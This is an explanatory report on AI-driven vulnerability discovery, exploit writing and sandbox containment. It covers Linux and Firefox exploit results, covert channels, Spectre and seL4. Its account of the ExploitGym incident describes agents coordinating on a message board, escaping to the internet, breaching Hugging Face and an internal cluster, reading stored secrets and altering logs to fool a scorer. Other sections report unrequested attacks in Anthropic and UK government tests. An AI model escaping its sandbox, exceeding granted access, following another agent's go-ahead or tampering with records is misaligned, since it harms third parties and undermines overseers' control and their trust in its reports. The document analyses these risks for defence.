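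By late 2026, more of the reports were real, and there were so many that maintainers struggled to keep up. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, who called themselves "completely overwhelmed". Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed time to write fixes.

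Many reports are also duplicates. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) explains that the kernel's security team often hears about an AI-found bug from several researchers on the same day. Under the new rules, fixes for such bugs go through the public process, because keeping them private "would protect nobody", and maintainers should seriously doubt any report that lacks a working reproducer (a small program that triggers the bug). Duplicate reports are good evidence that AI finds real flaws, because false reports would be less likely to agree. But adding up each company's findings would overstate the total number of flaws.

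Some developers see the pressure easing. In November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said AI had driven much of the kernel's recent repair work. In one part of the kernel, fixes were arriving faster than new bug reports, but he cautioned that most other areas had not reached that point, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm*.

Others think it is getting worse. The same month, Lorenzo Stoakes, a leading reviewer of the kernel's memory management code, gave up some of his duties. He said low-quality AI work made up about half of what he saw, "if not more", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Stoakes and Torvalds could both be right, because the quality of AI contributions may vary across the kernel, and someone who reviews every submission sees more of the bad ones.

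### From a flaw to a working attack

Many real flaws are of little use to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn the FFmpeg flaw into a working exploit. Mythos Preview also found a memory error in a program that cloud companies use to keep customers apart, but couldn't produce a working exploit for it. It found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them because other protections in the kernel blocked its attempts.

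The model did better when the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four Linux flaws into an exploit that gave full control. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that this ability worried Anthropic most and was one of the main reasons the company did not release the model generally.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and the previous model, Opus 4.6, a set of known Firefox flaws and asked for exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times. The test used part of the browser on its own, so not all of these exploits would have been complete attacks on a user's computer.

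In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a much larger result, in which an unreleased model found 948 distinct Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the search worked. One group of AI agents selected the 7% of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. Others found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours, and further agents reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated machines within 30 hours. Another group wrote 1,169 working exploits on machines with standard protections enabled. Many of these used the same flaws, so the exploits covered 948 distinct flaws.

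OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had produced 24 such exploits, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. TechRadar also says the report reads like marketing for the new model. But every exploit had to give the user full control, a result that is much harder to exaggerate than a list of suspected bugs.

The agents' results still needed checking. In an early run, they claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw instead of the one assigned. OpenAI then added an automatic check that each exploit used the assigned flaw, and its researchers still review every exploit and patch before sending them to maintainers.

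By the end of the ten-day project, 61 of the 948 flaws had fixes in the main version of Linux, another 43 had fixes on the way, and people were reporting and discussing 299 in public. If these groups don't overlap, they make up 43% of the total. Help Net Security credits maintainers for moving fast, while TechRadar takes the figures as a sign that not all of the flaws were new. Since several researchers often find the same bug on the same day, both are probably partly right. All 948 flaws require an attacker to already have some access to the machine, so none is enough to break into a company from outside.

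### Tests on simulated networks

A real attack takes many steps, such as stealing a password, moving from one machine to another and finding the data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models can complete such a sequence alone on simulated networks called cyber ranges. On a range that requires 32 steps, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a later checkpoint did so in 6 of 10 in May. Anthropic says the model was the first to finish both of the Institute's ranges.

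The improvement from three to six is weak evidence of greater capability because each version had only ten attempts. If both versions were equally capable, a gap of at least three would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. It matters more that a model finished the attack at all, because an attacker who can try again needs to succeed only once.

The Institute also studies how quickly models are progressing to longer tasks, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that the length of tasks models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months, based on general software tasks collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On the Institute's own cyber tasks, the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend.

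Cyber ranges are easier to attack than real companies because they have no active defenders who might notice an intruder and cut off access. A range's designers also know that it contains a route to the target, whereas a real network might have none. The results therefore show that a model can plan and carry out a long attack against a weakly defended network, but they don't show how likely it is to succeed against a well-defended lab.

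Ranges also test a different skill from finding unknown flaws. A model can get through many steps using stolen passwords, careless settings and known weaknesses, so the range results support the claim that AI can carry out attacks more than the claim that it finds flaws people missed.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

Developers also rate their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cyberattacks, High and Critical. Under the 2025 definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

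As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, the first time it had launched a model at that level. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating.

OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided what counts as well protected, so its rating is weaker evidence than a flaw that outsiders can examine. The rating advertises a powerful product to customers who want to secure their software, but it also obliges OpenAI to add safeguards and restrict access, which costs money and invites criticism. A company that only wanted publicity could get it more cheaply. The rating is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI believes its model is dangerous, but it reveals little about which flaws the model can find that people can't.

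### Faster, cheaper or beyond what people could find

People often conflate the claims that AI finds software flaws faster than people do, that it finds them more cheaply, and that it finds flaws people never could.

There is strong evidence that AI searches for flaws faster than people do. Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. Several Glasswing partners say they find bugs more than ten times as fast as before, and OpenAI's agents produced more than 2,000 candidate flaws in half a day. The rest of the process is slower because people still check most reports and fixes. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

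The evidence on cost is good but incomplete, because the table's reported computing costs leave out the salaries of the people who built each system and checked its findings.

| Search | What it produced | People's part in it | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final | 54 planted and 18 real flaws | Built the systems, with no help allowed during the contest | $359,000 for all teams |
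| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | A 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings | Gave the first instruction, checked serious findings | Under $20,000 |
| Mythos Preview on FFmpeg | A 16-year-old flaw and several others | Gave the first instruction, checked serious findings | About $10,000 |
| OpenAI's model on Linux | 948 flaws with working exploits | Designed the process, reviewed every exploit and patch | $1.2 million |

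OpenAI's total is just under $1,280 per flaw. DARPA's most quoted figure, $152, is the average cost of one successful task, such as a proof or a patch, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Dividing DARPA's total by the 72 different flaws gives about $5,000 each. DARPA notes that bug bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is rough because bounties are payments for success, not a measure of what a search costs. But no company could hire people to read every important file in Linux in 12 hours, and a human team would need many expensive specialists to produce 948 working exploits in a reasonable time.

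The cost of finding flaws also seems to be falling. *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), an AI Central newsletter, reports that the startup depthfirst found 21 previously unknown flaws in FFmpeg in June for about $1,000 of computing, a tenth of what Anthropic had spent on the same program. Anthropic may have already found some of these flaws without publishing them.

AI also lowers the skill a search requires. Greg Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin (an add-on for websites) that more than 40,000 sites use. It took him six hours (Otto, 2026, *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). Far fewer experts have examined a plugin like this than OpenBSD or Linux, so his find is stronger evidence that searching has become easier than that AI can find flaws experts can't.

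The claim that AI finds flaws beyond human ability has the least support. Apart from PHP2Shell, the best evidence comes from OpenAI's Linux run. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers counted ten techniques they had never seen, and outside kernel experts did not recognise them either. OpenAI has kept the details private for safety, so other experts can't yet judge how original the techniques are. Anthropic's researchers combined AI with formal verification, the use of mathematical proofs to check code. Sundararajan reports that in more than 100 open-source libraries, they found bugs that had survived trillions of test runs. This is evidence that random testing had missed the bugs, but a skilled mathematician might have found them.

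A new technique isn't necessarily beyond human ability, since people invent new techniques too. Experts could understand the published flaws once they had seen them, and maintainers could fix them. A fair test would give a team of specialists the same code and enough time, without AI, and compare their findings with the AI's. The test would be expensive, and it wouldn't show whether a better team could have found more.

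Whether AI finds flaws that people could not have found matters less to a lab than to a scientist. Old code in the lab's systems may have seemed safe because no attacker could afford to have experts read all of it. AI makes that reading affordable, so the code may now be at risk even if a person could have found every flaw in it.

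## Could a lab's own AI find a way out that its defenders never considered?

A lab runs its most capable models on its own computers, usually inside sandboxes built from ordinary software. A model that can find unknown flaws in Linux or OpenBSD may also be able to find them in its sandbox. Defenders can fix the flaws they know about, but it is harder to judge how far to trust a sandbox that may have others.

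### Why confidence should fall as capability rises

There is a general argument for expecting surprises:

1. When defenders call a system secure, they rely on a simplified description of it, such as a network diagram or a list of permitted actions.
2. The real system has properties that this description leaves out.
3. A powerful enough search can find some of these properties and use them to get out.
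4. Defenders should therefore have less confidence in a sandbox as the AI inside it becomes more capable.

Every description of a system leaves something out, since nobody can keep track of every transistor. But most of what it leaves out is harmless. A network diagram doesn't show the colour of the servers, for example, and no program can use that to escape. The argument therefore depends on whether a program could escape using any of the missing properties, and on how hard those properties are to find. It also doesn't establish how far confidence should fall. A drop from 99.99% to 99.9% would fit the conclusion as well as a drop to 50%.

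A sandbox test with no escapes does not rule out later ones. If a lab runs 1,000 agents in a sandbox and none escapes, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of such runs would end in an escape. If it then launches 30,000 agents, it could still expect up to about 90 escapes. The 0.3% limit also applies only to agents like the ones the lab tested, and a more capable agent may find exits that the earlier ones could not.

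### Lampson's confined program

Computer scientists have worried about this for more than 50 years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure it can't pass any to the program's owner.

Some leaks are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the program's owner can open, but others are harder to spot. If the owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, the program could encode a little information in the amount. It could also alternate between heavy and light work, which another program on the same machine could decode from the changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, because nobody meant the machine's speed to carry information. Even if the effect on speed is tiny, a suitable code can carry the message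 reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

Lampson proposed listing every channel and blocking each one, but he doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would work, but he considered that impractical. He suggested a weaker rule, that any program the confined one calls must be trustworthy or confined as well.

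A cheaper option is to limit how fast a covert channel can carry data. Like a cap on outgoing data, this protects model weights far better than it protects encryption keys. At one bit per second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 500,000 years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

Lampson's program also has an outside partner, its owner, who knows where to look for the message. An AI system without such a partner would need a channel that leads to a machine it can control, and fewer channels do.

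### Circuits that used more than their wiring

Experiments with evolved circuits are better evidence that a search can use properties the designers left out. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known one, by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex. He used a chip made of small cells that a computer can rewire, and let the search use 100 of them in one corner. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, far too fast to time the tones on its own, and many people thought the task was impossible.

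The computer started with 50 random designs and tested each on the real chip. It made the next 50 mainly by combining and slightly changing the better ones. After about 4,100 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the best design seemed to work perfectly.

Thompson then froze cells one at a time to see which ones mattered. Some had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. They must have influenced other cells outside the normal wiring, probably through a very local interaction with their neighbours. The usual description of the chip, as logic gates that affect each other only through their connections, leaves out such interactions.

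Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a similar surprise in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They used a search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. One high-scoring circuit instead picked up and amplified radio waves from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

Neither search used any knowledge of physics. Each kept changes that raised the score, and this was enough to find effects that the researchers had not planned for. But neither circuit had to get past a barrier, so the experiments don't show how often an unplanned effect would provide a way past one.

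### Spectre

The Spectre flaws show that a whole industry can work from an incomplete description of how its processors behave. A modern processor saves time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away. In January 2018, Kocher and colleagues showed in *Spectre Attacks* that the discarded work still affects how long later operations take. A program could use these timing differences to work out data it had no permission to read.

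Processors from Intel, AMD and Arm all had flaws of this kind, and chips had been guessing ahead since the 1990s. Programmers relied on a description that covered the result of each instruction but not its exact timing, so a program could be correct by that description and still leak secrets. Researchers had known for years that timing can reveal information, but it took about two decades for specialists, working without today's AI models, to demonstrate this version of the problem in public.

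### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification can rule out some unknown flaws. seL4 is an operating system kernel that isolates programs from one another. Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave only as a precise specification allows, whatever input they receive. If the proof's assumptions hold, that code can't contain the memory errors that AI systems are good at finding.

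The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, the hardware and a small amount of machine-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Another proof showed that seL4 can stop information from passing between programs that should be separate, but it did not cover leaks through timing. A processor with the Spectre flaw could therefore leak data between two such programs even though the proof is valid.

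A proof also can't correct a specification that allows too much. If the specification lets every program write to a shared folder, a fully verified system will let them exchange messages there.

Even so, a proof is very useful to a lab, because it replaces an open-ended worry about the code with a short list of assumptions. Defenders can test those assumptions or add other protection in case one fails. The main drawback is the labor required. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools, and Linux has thousands of times as much code as seL4.

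### Why an unknown exit may be hard to use

A sandbox with exits that nobody has thought of may still hold an AI system that can't use them. Thompson's full experiment took about 250,000 measurements on the real chip, with a score that reflected very small improvements. Earlier attempts that recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold failed. An AI system that tried to send radio signals from a server would usually get no score, because it couldn't tell whether anyone had received them. It would have to predict from theory how that particular machine behaves in that room.

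This is a good reason to doubt that an AI system could easily escape through an exotic physical effect, but it applies much less to software. A program that probes a network service usually gets a reply at once, and an error message may show how close the attempt came. Reinforcement learning can also provide feedback. An agent that finds a forbidden shortcut during training and earns a reward for it becomes more likely to look for similar shortcuts later.

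Physical barriers also limit what software can do. No program can send data over a cable that doesn't exist, or backwards through a properly built one-way link. Builders can make mistakes, and their description of a barrier may be incomplete, but it still offers far fewer routes out than a large program does. The SL5 designs depend on this. Most tests of AI agents, however, need some connection to useful software, and each connection may give the AI a way out that defenders missed.

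Defenders may also notice an AI's early attempts to escape. Lampson remarked that a misbehaving program may well be trapped when it tries to escape. Any failed attempt could raise an alarm, as it could with a human intruder. An alarm helps only if someone is watching, the records are accurate, and staff stop the run when they see something wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A group of OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could write exploits. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000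 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, which no human had asked for.

According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which serve real users. They gained administrator-level access to connected groups of machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single server to several of these groups in less than 13 hours.

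Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own tests until 20 July. The attack had already slowed before Hugging Face acted, and nobody has explained why. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process ended them but doesn't know what it was, so the incident is a poor guide to how far the agents could have gone.

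On 19 July, in later test runs, agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, and its technical report describes no theft of model weights. But an AI agent with hundreds of a lab's passwords and keys is a serious threat to its weights, as a disloyal employee with the same access would be.

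### Why the agents went so far

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to get a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

Many agents had already worked out the right flag in another way. They had also read the benchmark's paper, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. The attack was pointless either way, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag (OpenAI, *The Hugging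 Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is useful evidence about the agent's aims, but the victim still has to replace the stolen credentials. The evolved circuits had no harmful aim either. In each case, a search for a higher score led to something its designers had not intended.

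Several conditions made the behaviour more likely. About 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Agents were more likely to join the message board if they had harder tasks or reasoned for longer.

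Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on.

Some agents refused to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Another stopped because the action seemed unauthorised, then proceeded when a fellow agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. Refusals were too rare to matter much. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

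Working together also gave the agents far more feedback than any of them could have gathered alone. METR describes agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks and shared the results, so an attempt that ended one agent's run could still help hundreds of others. If escaping a sandbox takes trial and error, that protects it much less when a lab runs thousands of agents at once and they can share what they learn.

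OpenAI later found that its standard product instructions and controls could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This result from the company's own tests is encouraging but preliminary. It is about how often agents try to get out, not whether the sandbox would hold if they did. To measure a model's most dangerous abilities, a lab will often have to turn some of these controls off, so the sandbox has to work without them.

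### Warnings that staff saw

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were misusing a shared service during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
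| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of that service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known route and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

These dates support the claim that early attempts attract attention, but they also show that attention helps little if nobody connects the events. The staff who dealt with the July outage treated it mainly as a security fault in one service and repaired it. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

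OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which another system reads the agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had such monitors in July but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI's claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the monitoring should do well on this case.

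METR found that agents had also altered the record of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. All the changes it found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, though METR can't rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but either way, a lab should store its logs where agents can't reach them.

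METR's findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from the published report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR says it made mistakes and tended to accept the agents' own view of events. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

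### New flaws or ordinary mistakes?

The agents used both, often in the same part of the attack.

| What the agents did | Previously unknown flaws | Ordinary weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Communicated with each other | None needed | Supposedly separate agents shared one service |
| Reached the internet | Flaws in that service | The service itself had internet access |
| Entered Hugging Face | Flaws in its dataset system | Users' credentials were visible on the public internet |
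| Entered OpenAI's research cluster | Another flaw in the shared service | A publicly known Linux flaw, and keys left in readable storage |

The shared service supplied agents with software packages. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package service. In this sense, they found a way out that their defenders had not considered, and they found another after OpenAI closed the first.

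The type of weakness was old, however. Under Lampson's 1973 rule, a program that confined agents can call must be either trustworthy or confined itself. The package service had internet access, kept traces of one agent's activity where others could see them, and had flaws that agents could exploit. The defenders could not have listed those flaws in advance, but if they had applied the rule, they would have treated the service as a possible exit.

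Nothing in either report suggests that the agents used radio signals, heat, timing or any other unplanned physical effect. They did not need to, because software offered easier routes. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can find unexpected exits in software, but almost no evidence about physical ones. Physical exits will matter more if labs close the software routes, but the reasons to worry about them still come from evolved circuits and human discoveries such as Spectre.

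### Other labs and government tests

Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model carried out the breaches in tests going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The breaches were partly due to ordinary human error in setting up the barrier around the tests. Stronger models make such errors more dangerous, because an agent that reaches a real company's system instead of a simulated one may now be able to break into it.

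The UK AI Security Institute has also seen agents go beyond their instructions. In an incident report on its own cyber tests, it counted 19 unrequested actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. That would be a high rate for a lab that launches thousands of agents a day.

In a separate, fully simulated test, the Institute gave models the chance to attack targets outside their assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests and answers, were off, so customers should see such behaviour less often.

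The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. This count can't show how common the behaviour is, because it leaves out runs where nothing went wrong and incidents nobody noticed.

The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is what we would expect from the argument about capability, though it compares only two models. A model may complete more attacks because it is better at them or because it attempts them more often, and the completion rate alone doesn't show which. Better training might make a capable model less likely to try. Until a lab can show that its training has done this, an older model's record in a sandbox is a poor reason to trust the same sandbox to contain its successor.

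## Will AI help defenders more than attackers?

A model that can find a way out of its sandbox can also help the sandbox's builders find the flaw first. Labs already use their models to look for flaws in their own code and in widely shared software. Attackers have capable models too, so whether AI helps defenders more depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly its owner can fix it.

In June 2024, US federal cyber officials thought AI still gave defenders a clear advantage, although they already saw it helping beginners become better hackers, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024). AI systems have since begun finding serious flaws by the thousand.

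### What each side has going for it

A given version of a program contains a finite number of flaws, and once its owner fixes one, no attacker can use it. With a long enough search, the owner could in principle find and fix them all. The owner can also start searching before the program is released, with help from the source code, the design documents and the engineers who wrote it, while an outsider may have only the finished program or a login page. AI labs can check their systems with their newest models months before an attacker has anything as good.

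These advantages are weaker for a program that keeps changing. If developers add ten flaws a month and catch nine of them before release, the program still gains twelve flaws a year.

The attacker needs only one flaw the owner missed. Even a flaw the owner has found stays open until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Once the fix is published, attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and AI makes that comparison quicker. Some systems never get a fix, because their maker has gone out of business or nobody remembers that the machine exists.

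### A program with 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender finds each one with probability 0.9 and fixes it at once. An attacker, searching independently, finds each one with probability 0.5. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender missed it and the attacker found it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. On average, the attacker will have 5 unfixed flaws. The chance of having none is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the attacker has about a 99% chance of having at least one.

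Finding 90% of the flaws gains the defender very little. At 99%, the attacker's chance of having at least one flaw the defender missed falls to 39%, and at 99.9% to about 5%. Most of the benefit comes from finding the last few flaws, which are probably also the hardest to find.

It may be too pessimistic to assume that attackers and defenders find bugs independently if both use similar models. Linux maintainers already receive reports of the same AI-found bug from several researchers on the same day, and an attacker's model would probably find many of those bugs too. The table shows what happens when the defender has already found more of the bugs the attacker finds, and when some users have not yet installed the fixes.

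| Flaws the defender finds | Attacker's finds that the defender also made | Fixes not yet installed | Flaws the attacker can expect to use | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% (independent) | None | 5 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% (independent) | None | 0.05 | 5% |
| 90% | 99% | None | 0.5 | 39% |
| 90% | 100% | None | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 100% | 20% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% (independent) | 20% | 10 | Over 99.9% |

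If a defender finds every flaw the attacker finds and fixes them all in time, the attacker has no way in, even if ten flaws remain in the program. But if a fifth of the fixes are late, the attacker can expect to have ten usable flaws, and better searching hardly changes that number. Even if only 1% of the fixes were late, an attacker who found the same flaws as the defender would have a 39% chance of having a way in.

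Overlap also depends on which models the two sides use. An attacker with a different or newer model may find flaws that the defender's model misses, so defenders have good reason to search with several models. The example also assumes that every flaw is enough on its own to let an attacker in. Most real flaws are much less useful, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages.

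### How quickly each side moves

Attackers are exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure. VulnCheck found that half of the flaws first exploited in early 2026 came under attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). Attacks on about 23% of the flaws began on or before the day of disclosure, so even prompt patching would have come too late for some victims.

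The security company Rapid7 found an average gap of three days for 43 severe flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026 (Help Net Security, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). This does not contradict VulnCheck's figure, because Rapid7 counted only severe flaws, which attackers have more reason to exploit quickly.

Defenders have been getting slower at patching flaws. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw completely, up from 32 the year before. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, down from 38%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-found flaws, so that surge can't explain the slowdown but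 will probably add to it. A later Moody's study put the median for known exploited flaws at 87 days, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026).

Organisations may not be able to patch much faster. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports Verizon's finding that even at their best, organisations fix only 30% to 40% of known exploited flaws within a week of detecting them. Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, said, "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible." He advises organisations to reduce their attack surface instead.

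Fixes are also slow to write. Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, Anthropic's running totals grew by 3,491 reported flaws but only 532 fixes, or about 149 reports and 23 fixes a week. The backlog rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some reports will turn out to be false or unimportant, which will shorten the wait, but somebody still has to read them.

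The PHP2Shell flaws show how little time a fix can give defenders. A cloud company detected an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before PHP released its fix, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. Hackaday (2026) reports that the startup depthfirst later found the fix was incomplete, so even users who had installed it promptly still had a related weakness.

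Installing every update immediately has its own risk. On 17 November, an attacker published two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building AI agents, apparently using a stolen certificate. They stayed online for about an hour, so a company that waits a day before installing any update would have avoided them. But waiting a day to fix a severe flaw is also risky, because attackers may start using it within three days.

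### Few flaws exploited, but more than before

Most newly disclosed flaws never lead to a known attack. Google figures in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) show that monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but attackers had exploited only 0.23% of that year's flaws. The percentage is low partly because so many more flaws were disclosed. The number of exploited flaws still rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

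Google thinks most of this growth came from flaws that were already public, and that attackers may be using AI to study fixes and announcements. Zero-day attacks rose less, from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports a jump to 22 in August. If Google is right, AI has so far helped attackers more with flaws defenders could have fixed than with ones nobody knew about.

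So far, attackers have exploited flaws found by AI at about the same rate as other flaws. VulnCheck counted 1,061 AI-found flaws from the first half of 2026, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, which had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher as saying that AI was, for now, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. But most of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished, so attackers had not had the chance to learn from them.

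When attackers do want to use an AI-found flaw, they can move quickly. An AI agent built by Hacktron, the startup that later broke into OpenAI's code repository, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within seven days.

### ARTEX

In July 2026, after VulnCheck's count ended, a Chinese developer published ARTEX, a free tool for penetration testing. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The user gives ARTEX a goal, and AI agents plan the attack, carry it out and report the results. ARTEX has no model of its own but works with almost any, including models stripped of their safeguards. Microsoft warned that no single AI provider can therefore limit or fully observe its use, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China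 y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026).

Artex's developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and withdrew it in October, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). Copies still circulate, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* cites a count of more than 130 variants.

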